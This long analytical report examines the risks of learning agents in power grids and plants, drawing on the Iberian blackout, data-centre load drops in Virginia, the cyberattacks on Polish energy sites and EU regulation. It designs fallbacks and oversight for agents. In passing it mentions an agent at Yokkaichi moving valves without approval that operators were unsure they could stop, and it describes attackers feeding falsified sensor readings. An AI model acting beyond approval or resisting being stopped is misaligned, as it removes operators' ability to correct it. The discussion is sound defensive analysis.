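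| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops |

The first change in the table was a fall in output, with no large disconnection. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that reducing output by 500 MW at a power factor of 0.98 removes about 100 MVAr of reactive power absorption. The Granada transformer had been absorbing another 165 MVAr, so its loss raised the voltage again.

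Each plant that disconnected raised the voltage at the remaining plants, because it stopped absorbing any reactive power it had been drawing from the grid and the lines that had carried its output now carried less current. Albustami and Taha describe voltage control as negative feedback, which opposes a change, and this kind of cascade as positive feedback, which adds to it. The second large loss came 19 seconds after the first, and the third about a second later.

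Whether such a sequence stops depends on how much each disconnection raises the voltage and how far apart the plants' settings are. As a simplified example, suppose ten plants have overvoltage settings of 431 kV, 432 kV and so on up to 440 kV, and a disturbance raises the voltage to 431 kV. The first plant disconnects. If each disconnection raises the voltage by 0.8 kV, the voltage reaches 431.8 kV and the other nine plants stay connected. If each raises it by 1.2 kV, the other nine disconnect one after another. If all ten plants were set to 431 kV, they would disconnect together, however small the effect of each one.

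At 425 kV, the same grid could lose any one of these plants without causing the others to disconnect, so a test at that voltage would show nothing wrong.

By 12:33:19 Spain had lost more than 2,500 MW, including the earlier reductions. Generators on an alternating-current grid have to turn in step, and those in Spain and Portugal were now falling behind those in the rest of Europe. Protective equipment disconnected the alternating-current lines between the two. Operators had fixed the flow on the direct-current link to deal with the oscillations, so it continued to export power from a grid that was running short.

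### Why manual switching was too slow

At 12:32, Spain had connected about 58% of its shunt reactor capacity. The rest could have absorbed more reactive power, but a person had to decide to connect each reactor and then switch it on. According to Albustami and Taha, the panel found manual voltage control too slow for the final 38 seconds. Only equipment that responds automatically, such as generators in voltage-control mode, could have limited the voltage rise in that time.

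Operators had been switching equipment all morning. EPRI counts more than a hundred manual actions that affected the voltage. One reactor in the south was connected or disconnected six times in three hours. In one ten-minute period, operators disconnected 17 reactors, reconnected five lines and twice changed the voltage setting of the direct-current link.

Control rooms commonly use software that checks whether the grid could survive the next fault, but it typically runs only every five to fifteen minutes. After several quick switching actions, its latest result no longer reflects the current state of the grid. EPRI could not establish which tools the Spanish control room had or what they showed that day.

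The operators had noticed at least part of the problem. In recordings that Endesa gave to EPRI, they discuss the shortage of voltage-controlling generators in the south and say that the market's dispatch order, which favours cheaper plants, is an obstacle to starting more. It is unclear from the recordings whether they thought they had the authority to override that order. Some operators at Yokkaichi were unsure whether they had the authority to stop the agent there.

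### Load shedding for a different emergency

Spain and Portugal had automatic load shedding as a last defence. When generators supply less power than customers use, the grid's frequency falls. The load-shedding system then disconnects customers until supply and demand match again. It started on time in both countries, and the panel found that it met its requirements.

Spain had lost its generators because of high voltage, and load shedding tended to raise the voltage further because disconnecting customers removed equipment that absorbed reactive power and reduced the current in the lines. Load shedding can also remove some generation by disconnecting rooftop solar panels along with the homes they supply. The peninsula was already losing synchronism when load shedding began, so it probably worsened the collapse slightly rather than causing it.

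More inertia would not have prevented the blackout either. In the panel's simulations, Spain and Portugal lost synchronism even with significantly more of it. Inertia comes from heavy spinning machines and slows changes in frequency, and some early commentary had blamed the blackout on a lack of it.

The load-shedding system would have passed a proof test, but its designers had prepared it for a shortage of power. The panel recommends that future defence plans also cover fast changes in voltage. A learning agent's safeguards likewise need to be checked against different hazards, because a fallback that works perfectly for one can make another worse.

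### What the control rooms could not see

pv magazine reports that the companies running local distribution grids had no actual production data for generators below 1 MW, which are mostly rooftop solar systems. In the minute before the Granada disconnection, the net demand of these grids rose by about 317 MW. Part of the rise probably came from rooftop solar disconnecting because of high voltage, since data from two inverter manufacturers showed such disconnections rising with the transmission voltage. In a control room, this lost generation would look like customers using more electricity.

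Investigators could not fill all of these gaps afterwards. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel's statement that some plant owners had no fault records, so the panel could not explain why their generators had disconnected. Some other records had clocks that were too poorly synchronised to put events in order. The second and third large losses were a second apart, so a clock that was two seconds wrong could reverse their order in the records and confuse cause with effect.

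The plants' protection settings were also unknown. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, while generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. This left little or no margin even if every plant complied. Many plants did not comply, because their owners had set the protection to disconnect them at a lower voltage or without the delay that would let a brief spike pass.

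Some relays also measured a different voltage from the one the grid operator watched. When the Granada transformer disconnected, its 400 kV side was at only 417.9 kV. Many plants share a substation that collects their output at a lower voltage, such as 220 kV, and the voltage there can be too high while the transmission voltage looks normal. Transformers can correct the difference by adjusting their ratio, but the voltage rose faster than they could adjust that day.

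### Three voltage dips in Virginia

NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes how, on 10 July 2024, a fault on a 230 kV line in the eastern United States led data centres to take about 1,500 MW of load off the grid. Grid equipment automatically tries to reconnect a line after a fault, because many faults clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another short dip in voltage, for a total of six in 82 seconds. The line's protection cleared the fault correctly each time.

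Data centres have batteries and generators to keep their computers running through such dips. Many also have systems that count the dips and typically switch to backup power after three within a minute. The data centre then stays on backup power until someone switches it back. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of load disconnected from the grid and stayed off it for hours. The grid's voltage rose to 7% above nominal, and operators brought it down without serious trouble.

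The grid's equipment had not disconnected any of this load. Each data centre protected its own computers, and its operators could regard the transfer as a success. Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues in a personal commentary in Power Magazine, *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, that no individual setting was wrong. The industry had copied the same designs from site to site, and nobody had coordinated them with the grid's reconnection attempts.

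A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, when about 3,800 MW of load switched to backup power after another line fault in Virginia. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports preliminary findings from the grid operator PJM and the utility Dominion that the voltage rose when a first group of data centres disconnected, and that the high voltage caused a second group to disconnect about a minute later. This was the same kind of feedback as in Spain, but this time it died out. US regulators have ordered the first mandatory standards for such loads by the end of 2026, but PJM does not expect requirements for staying connected through a voltage disturbance until 2027.

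### Many agents, approved one at a time

These investigations did not examine learning agents, so their relevance to agents is an inference. Suppose a company installs agents at 100 solar farms, batteries or data centres, and engineers approve each one after testing it at its own site. The engineers have checked that each agent protects its equipment and obeys its limits, but not what happens when all 100 respond to the same event.

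Disconnecting from the grid is usually safe for a solar farm, and switching to backup power is safe for a data centre, but neither is necessarily safe for the grid if many sites do it at once. The same applies to an agent's own fallback. If the agents at 100 sites all depend on one cloud service and it fails, every site may change to its fallback settings in the same second, even though each handover went well in tests.

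#### When agents share a model

Agents that share a model may also share its mistakes. Suppose 100 agents each control one site, each has a 1% chance of wrongly disconnecting its site during a voltage dip, and the grid can cope with losing up to nine sites. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of losing ten or more sites is about 1 in 13 million. If all the agents run the same model and receive nearly the same readings, they may all make the mistake together, which would raise the chance to about 1 in 100.

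Both cases average one wrong disconnection per dip. Tests at a single site could not distinguish the two cases, because they would measure a 1% error rate either way.

The owner could limit how much capacity runs on one version of the model and install updates in stages, so that a fault appears at a few sites first. But variety alone is not enough. The Spanish plants had different owners, technologies and settings, but they still caused one another to disconnect because each loss raised the voltage for the rest.

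#### When agents pursue local goals

Agents with different models can still act alike if they respond to the same price. If 50 plants each reduce their output by 10 MW when the price falls, the grid loses 500 MW, as much as the reduction in Spain just before the first large disconnection. Market schedules already cause fast changes of this kind, and EPRI notes that changes at the start of the hour have contributed to past oscillations. Agents that earn money by responding sooner could shorten such a change from minutes to seconds, even though each would be doing its job well.

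The joint test therefore has to include the grid. Engineers could simulate all the agents together, expose them to the same dip or price change, and measure the total change in power and voltage. Some tests should start with the grid already close to its limits, because the ten plants in the earlier example look harmless at 425 kV. Engineers also need accurate protection settings and data on small generators, which the Spanish investigators struggled to obtain. Without them, a simulated grid may survive a disturbance that would black out the real one.

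No single owner can run this test if the agents belong to different companies. The grid operator is best placed to run it, but would need the right to see how each agent behaves and to limit how fast their combined output changes. However, Bialek cautions that engineers do not fully understand how thousands of electronically controlled devices interact.

### The case for faster control

The Spanish blackout is also evidence against leaving control to people, because the operators had too little time to respond. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and the panel recommends connecting shunt reactors automatically. France already connects about half of its comparable equipment this way.

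Many controllers acting alike could also have helped. If every wind and solar plant in the south-west had absorbed more reactive power as the voltage rose, together they would have opposed the rise. Plants in Portugal already controlled voltage this way. A shared response is a problem when it adds to a disturbance rather than reducing it, and a grid operator can test for this before connecting a plant.

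Albustami and Taha propose a more coordinated approach. Their software uses a physical model of the grid to calculate, for each possible event, the voltage that every overvoltage relay would measure before slower controls could respond. It then predicts which relays would act and looks for the cheapest fast change in reactive power that would prevent this. In simulations of four standard test grids, the software found an action that worked in every case it classified as preventable. On a larger simulated grid that reproduced the Spanish mechanism, it identified the event that would start the cascade. It also reports when it lacks the data to confirm that a plant is safe, which would have been useful in Spain.

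None of these remedies needs a learning agent. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) states that existing technology is enough to deploy its recommended solutions. An agent might still help by anticipating trouble earlier in the morning, when voltages were already fluctuating and operators had time to start more generators. It could advise the operators and leave the fast response to simple automatic controls.

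Fast control also carries risks, since the first oscillation came from a plant's automatic controls. Operators would have to decide beforehand what a fast controller may do, and test it together with the other controllers on the grid.

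## Old equipment and unstaffed sites: the attacks on Polish energy plants, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers damaged control equipment at at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and stopped a turbine at a heat and power plant. None of the equipment is reported to have used a learning agent, so the lessons for agents are inferences. But an agent that ran such sites remotely would depend on the same kinds of devices and links.

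Poland's computer emergency response team, CERT Polska, investigated both events. Its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (January 2026) covers the wind and solar farms, and its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (August 2026) covers the plant with the stopped turbine. Investigators disagree about who was responsible. According to Reuters' *Polish officials blame Russian domestic spy agency for Dec 29 cyberattacks* (2026), Polish officials pointed to Russia's domestic security service, the FSB, while the security company ESET pointed to Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence.

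### Thirty sites without contact

Each wind or solar farm feeds its electricity into the grid through a substation. Staff rarely work there. The local grid operator monitors and controls the substation from a distance, through a remote terminal unit (RTU).

The attackers disabled the RTUs, so the grid companies lost the readings and remote control. The farms kept generating, and Poland's transmission operator saw no effect on the stability of the national grid. CERT Polska warns that the attackers had enough access to threaten generation, but says the grid would have remained stable that day even if all 30 sites had stopped.

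The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* quotes a senior minister as saying the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. The technical analysis, however, does not suggest that losing the wind and solar farms would have caused a blackout. The minister's figure is similar to the number of customers who get their heat from another, larger plant that the attackers also entered. Security software on that plant's computers detected and blocked the destructive program.

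In two cases the attackers also disabled protective relays. This could be more dangerous than the loss of contact, because a site that keeps generating without a working relay may be unable to isolate a fault.

### A turbine stops during maintenance

The plant in the August report supplies heat to about 50,000 people. At about 07:00 its steam turbine and the system that treats its process water stopped. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so the plant's staff assumed one of them had made a mistake. At about 07:30 they began to reset the stopped controllers and reload the control programs from backups. The outage was short, and no customers lost heat or electricity.

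The plant reported the event to CERT Polska for information only. CERT Polska knew about the other attacks that day and treated the event as a possible attack too. Its investigation took more than three months and showed that the attackers had first explored the plant's network on 18 December. On the day of the attack they were active there from about 05:30 until 10:10, so staff spent more than two and a half hours restoring equipment while the attackers were still in the network.

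A contractor's error was a reasonable first guess, just as mechanical failure had been at Petro Rabigh in June 2017. In Poland, though, an outside organisation was receiving reports from several sites and could see that the incidents might be connected. CERT Polska now asks plants to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks. Owners of learning agents could likewise report unexplained actions, because several plants may run the same model and each may see only one odd event.

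### Passwords and software checks

Many of the damaged devices still had the default passwords that came with them or that an installer had set. CERT Polska found such passwords on RTUs from two manufacturers, on the relays, and on the small devices that connect older equipment to a network. Every affected farm had at least some of them. *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*, which carries an alert from CISA and the US Department of Energy, notes that this weakness is not limited to particular vendors. The alert advises owners to change default passwords immediately and to require suppliers to enforce password changes in future.

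There is some evidence that changing the default administrator password protected the operators' computers. At some sites the password had been changed, and the attackers tried to get into these computers but failed, leaving them undamaged. This was not a controlled comparison, but the attackers and the type of computer were the same across sites.

Companies in the industry also commonly use the same accounts and passwords at several sites. Too many logs are missing for CERT Polska to confirm that the attackers moved from farm to farm this way, but one stolen password would have been enough to get into every site where the owner had reused it.

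A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose a company has 30 sites, and each year there is a 2% chance that an outsider learns the password at any one of them. If every site has its own password, the company should expect outsiders to gain access to 0.6 sites a year (30 × 0.02). If all the sites share one password, a leak anywhere opens all of them. The chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

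The expected number of open sites is then about 13.6 a year (30 × 0.45), more than twenty times as many as before, although the staff at each site are just as careful.

#### Signature checks

At most of the affected farms, the attackers replaced the RTU's software with a damaged copy, so the RTU could no longer start. A digital signature is meant to prevent this. The manufacturer uses a secret key to calculate the signature from the software, and the device checks it with a matching public key before accepting an update. If anyone has altered the software, the check fails.

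CERT Polska lists four software versions on these RTUs. Three were too old to include a signature check. The fourth had one, but it was off by default, and nobody had switched it on at any of the affected sites. Switching it on might not have been enough, because a flaw in the check allowed attackers to bypass it. The manufacturer fixed that flaw in a version newer than any of the four.

#### How much of this was due to age

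Only the missing signature check clearly resulted from old software. A new RTU with a default password would have been just as easy to break into, and CERT Polska notes that the relays would have automatically disabled the vulnerable account if installers had followed the manufacturer's recommendations. An owner who wants to add an agent to an old fleet can therefore remove some of the risk before replacing any equipment.

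It is still a lot of work, because an owner with 30 sites and six devices at each needs 180 different passwords. Staff also have to be able to look them up at a substation whose network is down, so the password list can't exist only on the company's server.

### Whether the agent can trust its readings

An agent that manages many remote sites gets its information about them only from their RTUs and sensors. In Poland the readings stopped, which a control room can notice. At Natanz, Stuxnet apparently supplied normal readings while the machines were breaking. An attacker who can log in to an RTU might try to stop the readings or falsify them, so the agent's owner has to plan for both.

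Missing readings are a problem if the agent's software replaces them with a number. Suppose an agent balances supply and demand in a region with 30 wind farms, each producing 10 MW, and all 30 lose contact at once but keep generating. If the software records a missing reading as zero, the agent orders other power stations to supply another 300 MW, and the region then has 300 MW too much. If the software repeats the last reading instead, the agent's total is right at first. But if the wind drops and output halves over the next three hours, the total will be 150 MW too high, and the agent will have no way to detect the error.

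It is safer to mark the readings as unknown and give the agent an estimate with a range, based on measurements from equipment that does not share the RTU's network or passwords. For example, the grid company could use its own meter at the other end of the power line. Engineers also have to train and test the agent with readings missing from many sites at the same time. A test that removes one sensor at a time would not show what the agent does when 30 stop reporting.

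False readings are harder to detect. A common method is to compare similar sites and question any reading that differs from the rest. This works when one sensor drifts, but it offers little protection if all 30 RTUs accept the same password, because an attacker who can change one reading can change the others to match.

An agent that controls 30 sites has to log in to all of them. If it uses a single account, anyone who steals that account gains the agent's authority over every site. Separate accounts for each site would limit the damage, provided the agent's computer does not store all the credentials in one unprotected file. If the agent only needs to read a device, its account should not allow changes.

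Like any other software, a model that runs at a remote site could be replaced by an attacker, so the device that runs it should check the signature on every new version. The signature shows who approved the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model makes good decisions. Checking the version number alone is not enough. The damaged software in Poland had the number of a version that none of the affected farms had installed, but an attacker could just as easily have copied the right number.

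### What the agent does when it loses contact

The grid companies could not have reduced the farms' output remotely on 29 December, even if they had needed to. If an agent had been running at each farm, its supervisors would also have been unable to correct it or switch it off. Supervisors need to decide beforehand what an agent does in that situation, and each option has a weakness.

| When contact is lost, the agent | This may suit | What can go wrong |
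|---|---|---|
| Holds the last setting | A solar farm, for a few hours | A battery with 20 MWh left that keeps discharging at 10 MW is empty after two hours |
| Moves to a fixed setting | A site whose output the grid can spare | Many sites make the same change in the same second |
| Hands over to a simple local controller | A site with working automatic controls | The attack may have stopped that controller too |
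| Keeps making decisions from local readings | A site with an unreliable link | Nobody can correct the agent or stop it |

The cooling agents in Google's data centres and in the building trials could hand over to a simple controller. At the Polish heat and power plant, the attackers stopped the ordinary controllers. An agent working above those controllers would have been unable to command them or hand over to them. A hazardous process needs a further fallback that does not depend on those controllers, such as a separate safety system or hand-operated valves.

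Supervisors could also let the agent's authority run out gradually. They might renew its permission automatically every minute. After five minutes without a renewal, the agent would keep to a narrower range of settings, and after an hour it would hand over to the local controller. Short interruptions would then cause no disruption, and the agent would not stay in charge indefinitely during a long one. The times should differ between sites so that a fleet does not switch over all at once.

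Attackers can cut a link on purpose, so the fallback has to be safe even at a moment they choose. A battery that always stops discharging when it loses contact would be harmless on most days but not on a winter evening when the grid is short of power. Engineers should test whether the fallback would be safe at the worst time they can think of.

When the link is restored, commands that the control centre sent during the interruption may still be waiting to go through, and a set point from three hours ago could be wrong by now. The site should reject any command older than a few minutes. After an attack, staff should confirm who is at the other end of the link before they let the agent accept commands again.

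CERT Polska advises plants to treat a communications network they do not control as no more trustworthy than the internet, even if it is private. It also recommends allowing only the connections that a defined task requires. An agent that sends one set point and receives ten readings needs very little network access.

### Reconstructing the agent's actions

The attackers erased much of the evidence by resetting the devices that guarded the farms' networks. CERT Polska could not recover complete logs from any of these devices. At the heat and power plant, staff reset the controllers, which shortened the outage but accidentally deleted the logs stored on them. The manufacturer confirmed that those logs were unrecoverable.

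Investigators pieced together the August account partly from the records of an outside telecommunications company and partly by luck. The Record reports that one device ran older software that kept its event log through a reset; a newer version would have deleted the log.

If an agent had been running the turbine, the plant would have had three possible causes to consider that morning: the contractor, an attacker and the agent. To rule out the agent, investigators would need its commands, the readings it received and the version of the model that was running. Investigators can read a PLC's program to see what it should have done in a given state, but they have to run a learned model again with the same inputs. If the model's output is partly random, they also need the starting value of its random number generator.

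A complete record of an agent's decisions takes little storage. An agent that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. At 10 kilobytes each, the record takes about 2.9 megabytes a day, or roughly one gigabyte a year. The site could store a year of records locally and send a copy to a protected computer elsewhere as it writes them. It needs both copies because the outside copy stops receiving records when the link fails, and an attacker at the site may destroy the local one.

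#### Recovery or evidence

Staff who have lost a turbine in freezing weather are right to put the heat supply first. They can sometimes also preserve the evidence by fitting a spare controller and setting the old one aside, unchanged, for investigators. This is probably quicker than repairing a damaged device. But spares for old equipment can be hard to find, and an owner with several controller models needs at least one spare for each.

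The staff should also disconnect the plant from outside networks before they restore anything. Otherwise an attacker who still has access can damage the restored equipment or the spare. Disconnecting the plant would also cut off a remotely supervised agent, which is another reason to test how the plant runs without one.

Backups of an agent that keeps learning may include what it learned from an attacker's false data. The attackers were in the smaller plant's network for 11 days. If they had been feeding false readings to such an agent, a copy saved the previous week would already have been affected. At the larger heat and power plant, the first suspicious activity occurred between March and May 2025, at least seven months before the attack, although CERT Polska could not confirm that the same attackers were responsible. An owner who keeps only the last three monthly copies might therefore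 have no version from before an intrusion.

Those 11 days also gave the plant a chance to catch the attackers before they did any harm. The attackers failed to log in to a firewall, and they scanned the network on a Sunday. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes laboratory tests by the consultancy Booz Allen in which AI agents quickly found their way around unfamiliar industrial networks. That speed shortens the time defenders have.

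### Who can take over by hand

The heat and power plant had staff on site who could respond within about half an hour and who had backups of the control programs. Many plants do not know how long they could manage without their control systems. On 10 November, SANS (2026), a cybersecurity training company, presented the best recent figures, from the annual State of ICS/OT Security Survey of industrial security staff. SANS asked 696 practitioners whether their critical operations could run safely in manual mode, without central control, for more than 48 hours.

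| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Fully capable | 15% |
| Partially capable | 34% |
| Did not know | 40% |

The remaining 11% presumably answered that they could not. The 40% are perhaps the most worrying group, since a plant can find out by trying.

Two days is not long in this context. In the same survey, 31% of ransomware incidents kept the facility or system down for eight to 30 days (Hinton, 2026, *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*).

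A smaller group of senior executives was more optimistic when SANS asked how their plants would cope if the company's office IT were fully compromised. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, reports that all who answered expected production to continue, 38% of them indefinitely on isolated control systems and 62% for a time on manual controls. The two groups answered different questions, and a plant can lose its office IT while its control system still works, so the gap between them may be smaller than it looks. All the answers are self-assessments, and Hinton also points out that SANS does not state how many executives responded and that several of the survey's seven vendor sponsors sell tools for monitoring industrial networks.

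Only 29% of respondents test their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16% have never formally tested them. According to the executives, 83% of programmes require the office IT security team to attend incident drills but only 58% require plant managers and frontline operators, so the people who would have to turn the valves are often absent.

The survey did not ask about learning agents. An agent could make the figures worse if operators lose practice, as Bainbridge warned about earlier automation. Many plants already depend on very few people, and 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key employees would delay their response or put it at severe risk. An owner who installs an agent and doesn't replace experienced operators when they retire may save on wages for years before discovering that nobody can run the process.

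#### Manual operation at sites with no staff

A company would need 60 people who know the equipment to run 30 unstaffed substations by hand around the clock, with one operator at each site in 12-hour shifts. Few companies would employ that many for an event that may never happen.

Visiting every site even once could take days. If the company has five repair crews with six sites each, and each site takes two hours of driving and two hours of work, every crew needs 24 hours, or two to three days of normal shifts. Snow would slow the crews down, and so would devices that the attackers had reset to make them unreachable. The US alert therefore recommends that owners plan for devices that no longer work.

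The Polish farms kept generating without the RTU or the grid company, so a site does not always need a person or an agent to keep going. For this kind of site, the most useful preparation may be a simple local controller that can run safely for several days and cannot be changed by the agent. A chemical reactor or boiler, however, needs somebody who can keep it running or shut it down safely.

An owner can find out which sites can run on their own by disconnecting them one at a time in mild weather, with a crew standing by. If the owner intends to claim that they can run this way for more than 48 hours, the test should also run past 48 hours. The agent should stay off throughout, including any part that only gives advice, because operators who can see its suggestions are not running the plant by hand.

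## What governments ask of operators: the 2025 joint guidance and EU law

On 3 December 2025, less than four weeks before the attacks on the Polish energy plants, CISA and eight other agencies published joint guidance on AI in operational technology. The nine agencies are from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, the UK and the US. The European Union has gone further by making binding rules for some AI systems in critical infrastructure. Those rules will apply from December 2027 at the earliest, and it is uncertain whether they will cover an agent whose stated purpose is to save energy.

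### The joint guidance

The agencies set out four principles. Owners should understand AI and its risks, decide whether the plant needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafe mechanisms. The guidance is voluntary. BP, Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks, Palo Alto Networks and some Australian infrastructure organisations contributed to it. All the named companies except BP sell network or security products, so they stand to gain from advice to monitor and divide up networks, but the attacks at Petro Rabigh and in Poland support much of that advice.

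Before choosing AI, owners should check whether an established technology would do the job. In the agencies' fictional example, a company wants 30 days' warning of generator failures. It sets targets in advance, including 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and few false alarms. If the AI system misses these targets, the company has an agreed reason to remove it.

The agencies also recommend that contracts require suppliers to disclose which AI features a product contains and where the model runs, and to tell customers if they find that the AI can give improper advice. The contract should also let the operator turn AI features on or off. These terms matter most when AI comes as a standard feature of a control system, because the buyer may not have asked for it.

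#### Safety decisions and active control

The guidance's firmest statement is that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT. The agencies say this is because a model can invent a plausible but false answer. The words "such as" leave it unclear whether the warning extends to a small network trained for one task. The warning clearly applies to a language model that decides when to close a reactor's feed valve. It is less clear whether it applies to a language model that proposes how to recover from a failed pump, because the model makes no safety decision itself, but a bad proposal could create a demand on the safety system.

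The agencies advise owners to limit how much AI controls without a human in the loop. They do not prohibit such control or say how much is acceptable, so the agent at Yokkaichi, which moves two valves without approval, does not clearly conflict with the guidance. The summary of NSA (2025) calls for a human in the loop only in "critical decisions". If an AI system rewrites control logic, the agencies suggest a form of review by exception, in which safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state determine when a person steps in.

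#### Data out, commands in

The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI, so that the AI has no standing access to the plant's network. When data must reach a business network, they recommend sending it one way through a staging area that staff can audit.

A one-way link out of the plant works well for a maintenance predictor, but an agent that changes set points can use one only if an operator types in its commands. To avoid this, an owner could run the agent inside the plant, where the supplier will find it harder to update, or open a narrow inbound connection, but the guidance does not say which to choose.

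#### Logs, fallback and new failure states

Owners should list every AI component and everything that relies on it, and log each component's inputs and outputs. The log should record the AI under its own identity, separate from any person's or machine's account. If an agent uses an operator's login, nobody can tell from the log which of them changed a set point.

The agencies also want owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, such as a minimum level of AI performance. The guidance gives no figures, because suitable ones depend on the plant.

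The agencies write that adding AI inevitably creates new ways for the whole system to fail. They want operators to include these in safety and incident procedures, along with ways to bypass or replace the AI. Suppose an operator lowers the example reactor's set point from 80 to 70 °C because a pump is failing, and five minutes later the agent raises it again to save energy. Neither the pump nor the temperature controller has a new fault, but the old emergency procedure no longer works. It now needs a step to disconnect the agent before the operator lowers the set point.

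#### Doubts about explanations

The agencies are less confident about tools that explain AI decisions. They encourage owners to try these tools and advise operators to request an account of how the AI reached its output, but they call it an open question whether current techniques are adequate for OT. An explanation can also sound convincing when it is wrong, especially if a language model wrote it.

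The guidance also offers a more dependable check. It says staff should learn to test an AI's output against other sensors and their own senses. If an agent reports that a pump is healthy, a technician can feel whether it is vibrating.

### Safety components under the EU AI Act

The main duties in the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, apply to "high-risk" systems. Some AI systems are high-risk because they are safety components of products that already need an outside assessment under EU law, or are such products themselves. Others are high-risk because they are used for purposes listed in Annex III. One of these is to serve as a safety component in running electricity, heating, gas or water supplies, road traffic, or critical digital infrastructure. The annex does not list chemical works, so an agent like the one at Yokkaichi would probably be high-risk only if it were a safety component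 of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the EU's definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as performance optimisation, efficiency or automation does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

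#### The Commission's narrower reading

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret the category. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing from a law firm that advises companies on the Act, the draft covers a system only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity. The organisation using it must also be a "critical entity", which governments designate under a separate EU directive. The same agent could therefore be high-risk at one waterworks but not at another.

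The European Commission draws fine distinctions in its draft examples. It classifies AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not traffic analysis that does not directly trigger changes. AI that serves as a pressure sensor in a drinking-water network is high-risk, whereas a tool that predicts maintenance on a gas pipeline is not, because separate safety systems keep working. The Commission also excludes AI that forecasts grid imbalances because it finds no direct link between the forecast and the potential harm, although it accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability.

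The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) will not settle every case. They state that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and they date from May 2026, before lawmakers adopted the new definition. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

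#### What a high-risk system has to do

Most duties fall on the provider, which is the organisation that develops a system (or has it developed) and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify and reduce foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and test the system against criteria set in advance.

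Under Article 12, the system must be able to record events automatically. The provider and the organisation using it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. That minimum may be too short for investigating an intrusion. At the larger Polish heat and power plant, the first suspicious activity came at least seven months before the attack.

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it in a safe state. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Act does not require a person to approve each action an infrastructure agent takes. The organisation using the system must give its overseers training and authority.

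Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It requires resilience to errors and faults, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve it.

Providers of infrastructure systems assess their own compliance without review by an outside body, so their customers should ask for the test results as well as the declaration of compliance.

#### Systems that keep learning after sale

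The Act allows a high-risk system to learn after sale, but a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Changes do not count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance and included them in the first assessment. ISO/IEC TR 5469, by contrast, does not allow an agent to learn after sale if it can affect the demand rate on a safety system.

A provider could, for example, plan to retrain a pump agent every month on data from the same sensors, keep its permitted range of set points fixed, and reject any version that fails a set of 200 tests. A version within this plan would need no new assessment, but an agent that began to use another sensor or control another pump would be outside the plan. It is less clear how precisely the provider must predict changes in behaviour, since retraining is meant to change the agent's choices.

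The Act also requires providers to deal with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. An agent that learns from records of its own decisions can create such a loop.

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. Several co-authors work for advisory or compliance organisations, which may gain business when compliance is difficult. The paper also predates the final amendments and mainly concerns agents that plan tasks and use other software. A frozen controller with complete logs would avoid much of the problem.

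#### Dates now in force

The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Type of system | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure and other uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

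Other high-risk systems already on the market or in service when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, not just the units already installed. If a supplier lawfully sold the first unit in November 2027, a private water company could buy an identical one in 2032 and the high-risk duties would not apply. The amendments do not specify whether retraining counts as a significant change in design.

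### Self-evolving components under the Machinery Regulation

The European Parliament and Council's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It covers machines and their safety components, including software, and has special rules for "self-evolving behaviour". An outside body must assess any safety component that has such behaviour and uses machine learning to perform a safety function. An example might be a camera system that stops a press when someone comes near and keeps learning to recognise people.

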